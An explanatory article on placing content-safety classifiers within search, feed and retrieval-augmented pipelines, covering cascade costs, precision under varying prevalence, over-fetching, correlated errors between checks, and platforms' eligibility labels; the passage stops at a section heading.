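# Where to place safety checks in search and recommendation pipelines

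## How pipelines narrow millions of items to a few

Search engines, social media feeds and AI answer systems pick a handful of items from collections that can run to billions. They use what engineers call a cascade, a pipeline in which each stage passes a smaller set of items to a slower, more accurate stage. A fast, rough method fetches some hundreds or thousands of items, a slower model scores them, a further step reorders the best, and the reader sees perhaps ten.

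The companies that run these pipelines also want to keep some material away from some or all readers. They do this with safety checks, which are rules or classifiers (models that sort items into categories). A check can run before the first stage, at any stage, or after the last. Its position determines how many items it has to examine, how much time it has, and which facts about the reader it can use.

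*Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page outline from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, describes the standard order. The platform first removes items that break its rules, a step called moderation. Candidate generation, which search engineers call retrieval, then selects promising items from the rest. Ranking scores each candidate, and reranking changes the order for other aims, such as variety. According to published accounts, working systems broadly follow this outline, but they have more steps and apply safety rules at several of them.

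### One feed request

LinkedIn has a few hundred milliseconds to rank a member's feed when they open the app, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Some posts come from the member's own network. Finding suitable posts by strangers is harder. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026) describe a retriever that has a few milliseconds to select 2,000 posts from several million. It compares a numerical summary of the member with one for each post, and it applies several filters during the same lookup. A post can become a candidate only if LinkedIn's trust classifiers have approved it and the member understands its language, has not blocked its author, and has not already seen it.

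A light "preranking" model trims this set. The main ranking model then scores hundreds of candidates per request, predicting how likely the member is to linger on each post, like it, comment on it or share it. The system combines each post's predictions into a weighted sum, sorts the posts by that sum, and applies some further business rules to the sorted list.

Instagram's Explore page works in much the same way. In its account of the system, Meta describes several sources that each pick hundreds of items from a pool of billions. A light first ranker handles the resulting thousands, and a heavy second ranker handles only the 100 best. Its scoring formula has this form:

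$$\text{value} = w_{\text{click}}P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{like}}P(\text{like}) - w_{\text{see less}}P(\text{see less}) + \dots$$

Here each $P$ is a predicted probability and each $w$ is a weight that Meta's engineers tune. The formula doesn't measure harm directly, though the predicted chance of a "see less" tap may capture some of it. A final reranking step can address harm by removing or lowering items according to their "integrity" scores. "Integrity" is the industry's word for work against abuse and unsafe content. The same step can keep posts by one author from appearing in a row.

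### One search query

A search query starts from words, so the first stage can look quite different. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), from the U.S. government's antitrust case against Google, senior Google search engineer Pandu Nayak was asked whether the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020 and answered "maybe". A simple query can match as many as 10 million of them. For every word, the index stores a list of the pages that contain it, and retrieval goes through the lists for the query's words to find pages that are on all of them. The lists are too long to read in full, so Google sorts them to put likely good pages near the top and stops once it has tens of thousands.

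This sorting is already a filter in effect, because a page with a low stored quality score may never become a candidate, even though no rule has removed it.

A large set of signals then reduces the tens of thousands to several hundred, and machine-learning models adjust the remaining results' scores. Google runs one of those models, RankBrain, on only the top 20 or 30 results because it considers the model too computationally demanding to run on hundreds. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a later conversation with the same engineer, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), also describe components called "twiddlers", which rerank results that earlier stages have selected.

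Time limits are better documented for LinkedIn's job and people search. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves 1,000 documents from a collection of up to 1.3 billion. A small language model then reranks the top 250, and policy enforcement follows. The model must finish within half a second for 99% of requests. At busy hours, it scores 130 results on average instead of 250 to save computing power, so if it also produced a harm score, about half as many items would have one.

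Counts vary a good deal between systems. On a short-video service, *GRank* (2025) fetches 2,000 items and cuts them to 500 during candidate generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a typical search pipeline as narrowing millions of items to about 1,000, then to about 50, with the last and most accurate model taking 10 to 50 milliseconds.

### Why a cascade exists

The most accurate rankers, called cross-encoders, read the query and the item together as one text. A pipeline can't compute their results in advance because the input includes the query. The input is also long. *MixLM* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that one item's description in LinkedIn's job search can run to 2,100 tokens (word fragments).

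Borisyuk and colleagues report that such a model processes 290 items a second on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, when it reads full text. At that speed, one million items would take nearly an hour.

- All 1.3 billion documents would take one processor about 52 days, for one query.
- The top 250 take it less than a second.

Shortening the texts and using a smaller model raises the speed to 2,200 items a second. Replacing each item's text with a stored numerical summary raises it to 22,000 but slightly lowers ranking quality. Even at that speed, processing the full collection would take more than 16 hours.

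In general, if the collection has $N$ items and the accurate model costs $c_3$ per item, running it on everything costs $N c_3$. A three-stage cascade costs

$$N c_1 + n_1 c_2 + n_2 c_3,$$

where $c_1$ is tiny and $n_1$ and $n_2$, the numbers of items that survive the first and second stages, are small. The same sum applies to safety classifiers. A model that takes a language model's effort per item can examine 250 results during a request, but it can examine a billion documents only ahead of time.

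The drawback of this saving is that later stages can't recover an item that an early stage wrongly drops. "Unless we retrieve the right documents, you can't score them," Nayak told the court. Early stages also make more mistakes. In *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the retriever's scores matched users' actual behavior less closely than the reranker's did, and they treat reranking as a way to remove the noise in the retriever's scores.

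### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

What makes $c_1$ so small is the embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that a neural network computes for an item. Training arranges these lists so that things that belong together get similar numbers. In a two-tower model, one network (a "tower") encodes the user or the query, and another encodes the item. To compare them, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product:

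$$\text{score} = u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d$$

Comparing two lists of 512 numbers takes 512 multiplications, while a language model performs hundreds of millions for every token it reads. Neither tower uses the other's input, so a company can compute all the item embeddings beforehand and run only the user's tower when a request arrives.

That separation also limits the model. It cannot use facts about the user and item together, such as how often this user has read this author, which Meta says are usually the most powerful features. A single similarity score also averages over everything in the item. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a search for "a fintech founder in Berlin who worked in payments", where a profile that matches very well on most points can score high while failing one that the searcher requires.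 The paper's retriever scores the points separately, and in a live test the share of relevant profiles among the first ten rose from 63.7% to 79.0% for exploratory searches. A harmful passage in an otherwise relevant document could presumably have little effect on a single score for the same reason.

Nearest-neighbour search finds the items whose embeddings are closest to the user's. Comparing the user with every item is often too slow, so most systems use approximate search. An index groups the embeddings, or links each one to its neighbours, so that a request inspects only the promising regions. This is much faster but misses some true neighbours. LinkedIn's engineers instead scan every item using coarse 8-bit numbers, then rescore the best few thousand with more exact ones. This recovers 99.6 to 99.8% of what an exact scan would find. Either kind of search can include a condition such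 as "approved items only". This is called filtered search, and it has its own difficulties.

### When a language model writes the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system retrieves documents as before, then places the top results in a language model's input along with the user's question. The model writes an answer from those results. According to the Justice Department's notes, Google does this in its Gemini app with a fast retrieval service called FastSearch.

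Someone who reads a list of ten links can see where each comes from and skip the bad ones. In RAG, the model has already merged the documents, so a harmful one can shape the answer without the user opening it. The answer can also be harmful when every document is fine, for instance if the model combines harmless facts into dangerous advice. So checks can also be placed on the documents before they reach the model and on the text it generates. A classifier that checks the generated text is called an output filter.

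### What counts as harmful

Some content, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to hold or distribute at all. The operator has to delete it everywhere, including from search indexes and caches of earlier results.

Other content is barred only for some viewers. Examples include pornography on a child's account, a post by someone the viewer has blocked, a symbol that is unlawful in one country, and a salary file in a company's internal search results. The system should not delete this content, because other people are entitled to see it. Instead, it needs a viewer-dependent rule, one whose result depends on who is asking. The system cannot finish applying such a rule until a request arrives.

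Platforms also permit some content that they do not want to recommend, such as sexually suggestive photographs or claims of a miracle cure. Followers can still see it and direct links still work, but the system should not recommend it to people who don't follow the account. Filtering can also apply to the user history behind recommendations. One of the sources for Instagram's Explore looks for items similar to those a user has liked or saved, and Meta's engineers say they remove objectionable images and widely reported posts from that history before using it. The posts stay on Instagram, but this source does not use them to find similar items.

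### How a classifier goes wrong

A harm classifier usually gives each item a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as harmful. Three numbers describe the result. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. (Search engineers also speak of a retriever's recall, meaning the share of relevant items that it finds.)

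Suppose a collection of one million items contains 10,000 harmful ones, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The classifier catches 9,000 harmful items and misses 1,000. It also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless items, so its precision is 31% (9,000 of the 28,800 flagged items). A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless items but miss more harmful ones.

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of harmful items in the set. With prevalence $p$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

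$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

If only 1,000 of the million items were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 4%.

### Removing or lowering, in advance or on request

*Re-ranking*, a page from Google's course on recommender systems, explains that late in the pipeline a system can remove a candidate with a hard filter or change its score. Demotion lowers an item's score or position, for example by replacing the score $s$ with $s - \lambda h$, where $h$ is the classifier's harm score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

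Demotion does less harm than removal when the classifier is wrong, since a harmless item only drops some places. But its effect depends on how many items compete for the available positions. Among 1,000 candidates for ten positions, a demoted post probably won't appear. If a rare query matches only eight pages, all eight appear, including the demoted ones, so demotion is not enough for illegal material.

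A check can also run either when someone posts an item or when a user makes a request. When an item is posted, a slow model or a human reviewer can examine it once and store an eligibility label, which records whether the system may recommend the item and to whom. Reading the label later takes very little computation, but the label can go out of date and contains no information about the person making the request. A check at request time can consider the viewer, the query and the rest of the list, but it must finish within milliseconds. Many rules need both. For example, a stored label marks a video as adult, and a check at request time compares that label with the viewer's age.

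Caching lets a pipeline reuse work done before a request arrives. LinkedIn's search takes more than half of its ranking scores from a cache, and Meta computes some users' recommendations in advance, during off-peak hours. A list computed in advance reflects only the classifier results available at that time, unless a later step checks the items again.

The table sets out the places for a check in pipeline order; the last two exist only in RAG.

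| Place of the check | Items to examine | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Before indexing | Every new or changed item, once | Full content, author's record, human review; no viewer and no query |
| Candidate generation | The whole index, by way of stored data | Eligibility labels, embeddings, the viewer's age, country and blocks; no close reading of the item against the query |
| Ranking | Hundreds to a few thousand | All of the above, plus predicted actions and the history between viewer and author |
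| Reranking | Tens to hundreds | Scores from the ranking stage and the other items in the list |
| Final filter | The items about to appear | The exact selection, the newest labels and the viewer's current permissions |
| Before the language model reads | The top documents or passages | The question and the full text of each document; no answer yet |
| Output filter | One answer | The question, the documents and the finished text |

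## What changes when the same check moves earlier or later

This section uses an invented example throughout, in which a platform has one harm classifier and must decide where in the pipeline to run it. The collection has 100 million items, of which 100,000 (0.1%) are harmful. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each request fetches 1,000 candidates, 10 of them harmful, and ranking then produces a top 100 with 3 harmful items.

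| Where the classifier runs | Items examined | Harmful among them | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 100 million | 100,000 | 90,000 | 999,000 | 8% |
| Candidates for one request | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Top 100 for one request | 100 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.97 | 74% |

The fractions are averages over many requests. Eleven of every twelve flagged items are harmless when the check runs on the whole collection, compared with about one in four when it runs on the top 100. The classifier is the same in each row, and only the prevalence changes, from 0.1% to 1% to 3%. At the same recall, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 48% precision on the whole collection, and about 0.03% to reach 74%.

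Harmful items can be this rare even where one would expect many. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, classified German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Of the training tweets labelled for whether they contained violence, 96.8% contained none and 0.2% glorified it.

### Does harm become more common down the pipeline?

In the invented pipeline, the check's precision rises at later stages because candidate generation and ranking happen to favour harmful items. If their selections were unrelated to harm, 1,000 candidates would contain one harmful item on average, the top 100 would contain 0.1, and precision would stay at 8% at every stage. If they pushed harmful items down, so that on average only 0.01% of the top 100 were harmful, precision there would fall below 1%.

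Ranking can make harmful items more or less common among the top results. A ranker that predicts clicks will favour harmful posts if people click on them more, while a search engine that sorts pages by stored quality scores may push harmful pages down. The query also matters, since a search for an illegal drug presumably fetches more harmful pages than a search for a bread recipe. An operator therefore can't work out the prevalence of harmful items at one stage from a figure measured at another, and has to sample items and count the harmful ones at each stage.

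### Why higher precision doesn't mean fewer mistakes

Moving the classifier later in the pipeline does not make it more accurate, so the table alone does not justify checking late. If the classifier looks only at the item and always gives the same answer, a harmless post that it wrongly flags will be missing from every reader's list, wherever the check is placed. Whether the check runs early or late, a reader's top 100 loses about one harmless item and still contains about 0.3 harmful items, assuming that the harmful items the classifier misses rank about as well as those it catches.

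The precision figures differ because they count different things. The figure for the whole collection counts every flagged item once, including the many that no reader would have seen. The top-100 figure counts only flagged items that were about to appear, and it counts a popular item each time it comes up.

This matters most when people review the flags. At one minute each, the 1,089,000 items flagged in the whole collection would take reviewers about 18,000 hours, mostly spent on harmless items with few readers. An operator could instead have reviewers start with the items that most often turn up as candidates. Moving the check later can also reduce mistakes if it allows a different check, such as a slower model that reads the query, but the improvement then comes from changing the check rather than moving it.

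### One label per item or one check per request

Labelling the invented collection once takes 100 million classifications. Suppose the platform also handles 10 million requests a day.

- Checking all 1,000 candidates on every request takes 10 billion classifications a day.
- Checking the top 100 takes 1 billion.
- Checking only the ten items shown takes 100 million, so it costs as much every day as labelling the whole collection once.

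If a million items are new or changed each day, keeping the stored labels up to date takes a million classifications, a hundredth of what the least demanding request-time option needs. The platform has to redo all 100 million classifications whenever it changes its classifier or its definition of harm. One processor could do that in under 13 hours at the 2,200 items a second that LinkedIn's engineers report for their shortened-text ranking model.

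Delay is usually the harder limit for a request-time check. At the same speed, checking 1,000 candidates on one processor takes 0.45 seconds, nearly all of the half-second that LinkedIn allows its search ranker, so slower classifiers would take too long. Steigerwald and colleagues' system takes a majority vote of nine fine-tuned language models and needs 6 to 13 seconds per tweet when the models run one after another. Checking the top 100 tweets that way would take at least ten minutes. The same ensemble could still label a collection in advance, since 1,000 copies running in parallel would process 100 million tweets in one to two weeks.

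As a compromise, the system can check an item the first time it becomes a candidate and store the result. This avoids checking items that never become candidates, but the first request for each new item either waits for the check or goes ahead without it.

### Fetching more than the page needs

A check that removes items late leaves gaps in the list. Say the page needs $k$ results and the check removes a share $r$ of the items it examines. If the system fetches $n$ items, $n(1-r)$ remain on average. Setting this equal to $k$ gives

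$$n = \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

In the example, the check flags 3.67 of the top 100 items, so $r$ is 3.67%. Filling a page of ten results then takes 10.4 candidates on average, or 11 in practice. But on some requests the check will flag two or more of the 11. If it flags items independently, the page will have fewer than ten results on about 6% of requests. With 12 candidates, that drops below 1%.

The number of candidates needed rises steeply as the pass rate, $1-r$, falls. Returning ten results takes 20 candidates at a pass rate of 50%, 100 at 10% and 1,000 at 1%. A low pass rate is unlikely for a harm classifier but common for a rule that depends on the viewer. For example, an employee searching a company's files may have permission to open only one in a hundred.

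An average removal rate can also hide the queries that need the most extra items. Suppose nine queries out of ten lose 1% of their candidates and the tenth loses 60%. The average loss is 6.9%, so fetching 11 items would seem enough to fill a page of ten, but the tenth query needs 25. Queries with such high losses are likely to be the sensitive ones, for which a short or empty page is most noticeable.

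If the check runs after the compute-heavy ranker, the ranker has to score every extra item, including those the check then removes. Running the check before the ranker avoids this, and filtered search can avoid the over-fetching as well, though it has drawbacks of its own. A system can also fetch more candidates when it runs short, but this further delays the requests that have already taken longest.

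### Later stages can only choose from what retrieval found

Over-fetching works because a later stage can always remove an item. It can't add one that the candidate generator never fetched. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, express this limit as a formula. In their model the system shows one item per request and earns a reward, such as a click. Let $r^*$ be the reward of the best item in the collection, $\tilde r$ the reward of the best candidate, and $r$ the reward of the item shown. Then

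$$r^* - r = (r^* - \tilde r) + (\tilde r - r).$$

The term $r^* - \tilde r$ is the loss at the candidate stage, and $\tilde r - r$ is the loss at the ranking stage. If the best item is worth 0.9, the best candidate 0.6 and the item shown 0.5, a perfect ranker could recover 0.1 of the lost 0.4, because the other 0.3 was lost at the candidate stage.

Hron and colleagues prove that a ranker with a guaranteed limit on its losses can keep that limit whatever candidates it receives. So as rankers improve, the candidate stage accounts for more of the remaining loss, unless it has a similar guarantee. In their tests on Amazon product reviews, most of the loss came from the candidate stage when there were few candidate generators and from the ranker when there were many. Chance explains part of this, because about 10% of items in that test earned the reward, so ten generators picking at random from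 separate pools would find at least one rewarded item 65% of the time.

They also show that training each candidate generator separately can give results no better than random recommendation. Two common methods are to train every generator on all user feedback, or to train each one only on feedback about its own pool of items. For each method, they construct a case where it keeps losing reward however much data it gets, while the other method succeeds. These cases are small and designed to make the method fail, and the experiments did not use a working platform, so it's unclear how often this happens in practice.

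The theory concerns reward, not safety, but the same reasoning applies to a filter. If an early filter drops a harmless item that was the best match, it adds to the loss at the candidate stage and no later stage can make up for it, whereas a later check can still catch a harmful item that the filter misses. This is a reason to make the early check remove items more cautiously. Suppose a higher threshold gives the invented classifier a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. On the whole collection it would flag 50,000 harmful items and 9,990 harmless ones, a precision of 83%, and leave the doubtful cases to a later check. Illegal material is different because the operator isn't allowed to keep it in the index, and so has to accept more wrongful removals.

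Wrongful removals are also hard to notice. Mao and colleagues point out that a recommender may never receive positive feedback on items it removed before display. Their model gives those items a default value of zero, the same as items that users saw and ignored. A ranker trained on such data could learn to treat wrongly removed items, and others like them, as unwanted.

### Evidence from research on fairness

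The same limit affects efforts to treat sellers and authors fairly. Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, describe candidate sets that are "irrecoverably unfair". Their example is a shop whose first stage underestimates the relevance of small businesses' products. If too few of those products become candidates, a fair reranker can't correct the shortage. The known fairness methods for later stages can't simply be moved to the first stage, because their computing time grows at least in proportion to the number of items.

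The method sets a separate cut-off for each group of items. It uses past clicks, corrected for the fact that users see only some results, to compute a cautious lower estimate of how many relevant items each cut-off would let through. It then picks the smallest cut-off whose estimate meets a target. Two versions of the method guard against unlucky estimates in different ways. In 50 simulated runs on a public search dataset, only these two versions consistently found enough relevant items for both groups tested, pages with past clicks and pages without.

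When Wang and Joachims made the relevance model less accurate for the pages without clicks, the method let more of those pages through to compensate. Maintaining fairness then took more time in the next stage because the ranker had more items to score. A safety filter could create the same shortage of relevant items if it wrongly flagged, say, 1% of posts overall but 10% of posts in one dialect. A quota for each group that counts only relevant items that pass the filter might help, although nobody in this work tested that.

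*Random Isn't Always Fair*, by Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter (2022), uses a toy example to show that shuffling candidates can spread views less evenly than ranking them by relevance. There are ten users and ten authors, and each user gets four candidates and looks only at the top one. Ranking by relevance gives every author exactly one view. One author, J, is in all ten candidate sets, usually in last place. Shuffling gives J a one-in-four chance of being on top for each user, so J gets 2.5 views on average, while six other authors fall to 0.75.

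This can happen in real systems, they explain, because platforms fill small candidate sets with popular items. They propose boosting the ranking of items that appear in few candidate sets. In a simulation with 1,000 items, the top 1% of items got more than 20% of all views with shuffling, but only 2% with their method. They warn that if candidate sets are unequal enough, equal exposure may be impossible without changing the sets.

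If the system fills the gaps left by a safety filter with the same few popular posts, a single harmful post that the classifier missed could reach a very large number of people. A reranker that processes one list at a time would not detect this, because the post takes up only one place in each list.

### How much a second check adds

Platforms can also run a check at more than one stage. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which back up reliable normal operation with monitoring and emergency plans. It argues that combining techniques is better than depending on one, because no single technique is reliable enough.

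How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same items as the first. If each check misses a share $m$ of harmful items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that slips past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

With $m = 10\%$, this gives 1% when the errors are independent, 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% when they are identical. The table applies these figures to the invented collection, assuming that the system removes anything either check flags and that false alarms have the same correlation as misses.

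| Errors of the two checks | Harmful items that slip past both | Harmless items that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 1.99 million |
| Correlation 0.5 | 5,500 | 1.49 million |
| Identical | 10,000 | 1.00 million |

Two checks that err in different ways catch more harm than two that err alike, but they also remove more harmless material. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for the layers that protect an AI assistant, where the miss rates multiply to give a smaller combined rate, while wrongly blocked requests add up.

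On the whole collection, the second check would mostly raise false alarms. The first check has already removed nine tenths of the harmful items, so only about 0.01% of the remaining items are harmful. Even with independent errors, the second check would catch another 9,000 harmful items while flagging about 989,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.9%. If a platform instead removed only items that both checks flag, it would remove 81,000 harmful and 9,990 harmless items, again assuming independent errors. Precision would rise to 89%, but the share of harmful items missed would nearly double, to 19%.

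Correlated misses also make a check's test results misleading. At a correlation of 0.5, a second check that catches 90% of harmful items in an ordinary test set catches only 45% of those that reach it in the pipeline, because the first check has already removed the easy ones.

### When do two checks miss the same items?

Errors can be correlated even when the two checks have nothing in common, because some items are simply harder than others. Suppose that 80% of harmful items are easy, with a 2.5% chance of a miss, and 20% are hard, with a 40% chance. Each check misses 10% overall. If the two err independently on every single item, the share that both miss is

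$$0.8 \times 0.025^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 3.25\%,$$

more than three times the 1% that simple multiplication predicts. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification without communicating. Their programs still failed together significantly more often than they would have if the failures were independent. The paper mentions ambiguous specifications and shared training as reasons programmers make the same mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that a second, different version improves reliability, but that researchers disagree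 about how much.

Shared training data usually makes models more likely to fail the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on one shared sample of people with models trained on separate samples from the same source. They divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. This ratio was generally higher with a shared sample. Error rates were nearly identical in the two set-ups, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would not have seen the difference.

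There were exceptions, and the two set-ups became more alike as the samples grew. The models also predicted different things, such as employment and health insurance, so the result applies only indirectly to two classifiers that both look for harm. Building on a shared foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results. Image models trained from scratch on one small dataset failed together more than those built on a shared foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the small dataset.

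It's also difficult to tell whether models fail on the same item because their training was similar or because the item is hard. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) notes that an item may seem hard only because all the models have similar designs or similar gaps in their training data.

Buying the second check from another company may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. However, the 60% measures which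 wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong. A harm classifier that misses an item has only one wrong answer available, so this figure can't be used as a correlation in the formula above.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. If the misses of two harm classifiers were that strongly correlated, about 8% of harmful items would get past both, hardly better than with one check alone. But the forecasting results probably overstate the problem for classifiers, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, whatever data they learned from.

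In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) discuss language models that label political texts, a task closer to harm classification than forecasting or answering exam questions. They argue that a model's pattern of errors depends heavily on the task, and they recommend comparing a varied set of models rather than just one or two. Overlap measured on forecasts or exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to overlap among harm classifiers.

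The German tweet classifiers give some idea of which kinds of variety matter. Steigerwald and colleagues chose their nine voters to make different mistakes, and the system came first in all four parts of the competition. Voters that shared a model and a training method but trained on different portions of the data mostly agreed, as expected, since any two portions were three quarters the same. Disagreement came from using different models, training methods, or sets of categories, even though all the voters drew on the same collection of tweets. The true labels of the test tweets were secret, so these figures measure how often the voters disagreed, not how often they were wrong together.

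A platform that wants a useful second check should therefore probably change the model and its training method, not just the supplier, and then count how many items both checks miss in a sample known to be harmful. Placing the checks at different stages may also help, because each can then use different information and one may catch a harmful item that the other misses.

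## Keeping items out before retrieval

The earliest check can happen when someone uploads an item, and the platform can then give it an eligibility label. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes most of the steps.

### From upload to stored label

TikTok's automated systems examine each video before it appears on the service. They analyse the images, audio, title and description, and look for close copies of material TikTok has already identified as a violation. To detect images of child sexual abuse, they also compare files with digital fingerprints compiled by child-protection organisations. If the systems find nothing, the video is published. If they detect a clear violation, such as nudity, with high confidence, they remove the video. Doubtful videos go to human moderators and appear only if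 the moderators find no violation.

The same examination identifies videos that TikTok allows but restricts to adults or keeps out of For You, its main recommendation feed. TikTok reports that over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 had not yet been viewed.

A label can change after publication. TikTok sends videos with many views back to its moderators, because a harmful video that becomes popular does more damage. Moderators also review a video again when users report it or its creator appeals.

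X labels posts with a service called Grox, according to the For You feed code that X (2026) released in May. Grox classifies posts by category, detects spam and breaches of X's policies, and computes embeddings. X applies some labels late. Its filters for blocked authors and muted words run before ranking, but its filter for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore runs only after ranking has selected the posts to show. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to a later release of the code, notes that X left out Grox's prompts and blanked several severity cut-offs, so outsiders can see which kinds of label exist but often not how bad a post must be to get one.

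Each new or changed label then has to reach the index that retrieval searches. This is harder than updating a database entry, because many nearest-neighbour indexes are graphs that link each item to similar ones. *FreshDiskANN* points out that graph methods at the time supported only static indexes, which can't reflect changes as they happen. Krishnaswamy, Manohar and Simhadri, in *The DiskANN library*, describe newer indexes that maintain their recall through a stream of updates. An operator can also store the labels in a separate table that the search checks for each item, so that a changed label takes effect at once without changing the graph.

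### Allowed on the service but not recommended

Under TikTok's guidelines, as ConductAtlas' *Tiered Content Moderation Framework* recorded them in August 2026, moderators can leave a video alone, remove it, restrict it to adults, or make it ineligible for the For You feed. An ineligible video stays on its creator's profile. According to TikTok's filing, the subjects that can make a video ineligible include gambling, unoriginal content and sexually suggestive content, and TikTok may also make some of this material harder to find in search.

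Every video by someone under 16 is also ineligible, whatever it shows, to protect the author rather than the viewer. The European Commission appears to think the age limit is too low. In July 2026 it sent TikTok preliminary findings that minors' accounts don't meet EU safety standards. A summary by Malta's data protection authority, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (IDPC, 2026), mentions that TikTok can recommend public posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

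Instagram has two sets of rules. Its Community Guidelines determine what it removes, and its stricter Recommendations Guidelines list five categories of content that it allows but may not recommend. The two often divide a single subject between them:

- Instagram removes graphic violence, and it may not recommend a video of people fighting.
- It removes posts that encourage suicide, and it may not recommend posts that discuss it.
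- It removes attempts to sell most regulated goods, and it may not recommend posts that promote vaping.

Meta says it has separate Recommendations Guidelines because recommendations come from accounts the viewer hasn't chosen to follow. Its system descriptions show the same division. For posts from followed accounts, *Instagram Feed AI system* mentions removing only those that break the Community Guidelines. For posts from other accounts, *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a pool of photos and videos that follow "quality and integrity rules". *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* is more explicit that the pool excludes anything that breaks either set of guidelines, so the check comes before any ranking. *Instagram Explore AI system* describes retrieval and two ranking stages but doesn't mention an eligibility check, although the Recommendations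 Guidelines apply to Explore.

YouTube similarly leaves up "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, but does not proactively recommend them. It says these videos make up a fraction of 1% of what people watch on YouTube in the United States.

Platforms can also label whole accounts. Instagram tries not to recommend accounts that have bought "likes" or repeatedly shared ineligible posts, which affects everything those accounts publish. With account labels, the platform doesn't have to judge each post separately, but one mistake about an account makes all its harmless posts ineligible.

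### Wrong, missing and outdated labels

A mistake in a stored label affects every request that reads it. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. Automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and TikTok put the precision of those automated decisions at 97.6%. If these figures describe the same set of items, automated systems removed about 2.5 million items by mistake.

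Appeals correct some of these mistakes. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. The error rate across all decisions is probably much lower, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. But people can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and an eligibility label is much easier to miss than a removal. TikTok explains why a video is ineligible, and lets users appeal, in an analytics menu that they first have to turn on. Instagram lets people with professional accounts check whether it may recommend their posts. Other users might notice only that fewer strangers see their posts, which can happen for many reasons.

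A classifier can mislabel many items in a language it handles badly without much effect on its overall figures. In the invented collection from the previous section, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checks 100 million items. Suppose 2% of the items are in a language where its recall is only 50% and its false-positive rate is 5%. It would miss 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful items in that language and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Yet its overall recall would fall only to 89.2% and its overall false-positive rate would rise only to 1.08%, so an operator has to measure each language separately to see the problem. TikTok says it moderates in more than 70 languages and publishes its guidelines in more than 40, so some creators presumably can't read the rules in their own language.

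The filter needs a default for new items that have no label yet. A filter that removes items marked "harmful" will let them through, while one that keeps only items marked "approved", as LinkedIn's retriever does, will hold them back. If the invented platform receives a million items a day and takes ten minutes to label each, about 7,000 are waiting at any moment, of which about 7 are harmful. The first filter exposes viewers to those 7, and the second delays the rest by ten minutes. That delay matters for breaking news but seems acceptable in a feed for children.

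Labels also go out of date because an item's context changes. TikTok blocks hashtags that become "overwhelmingly associated" with content that breaks its rules, so a hashtag that was harmless at first may not stay that way. Reviewing popular videos again catches outdated labels where they affect the most people, but videos with few views can keep old labels indefinitely.

### Why one index can't hold every viewer's rules

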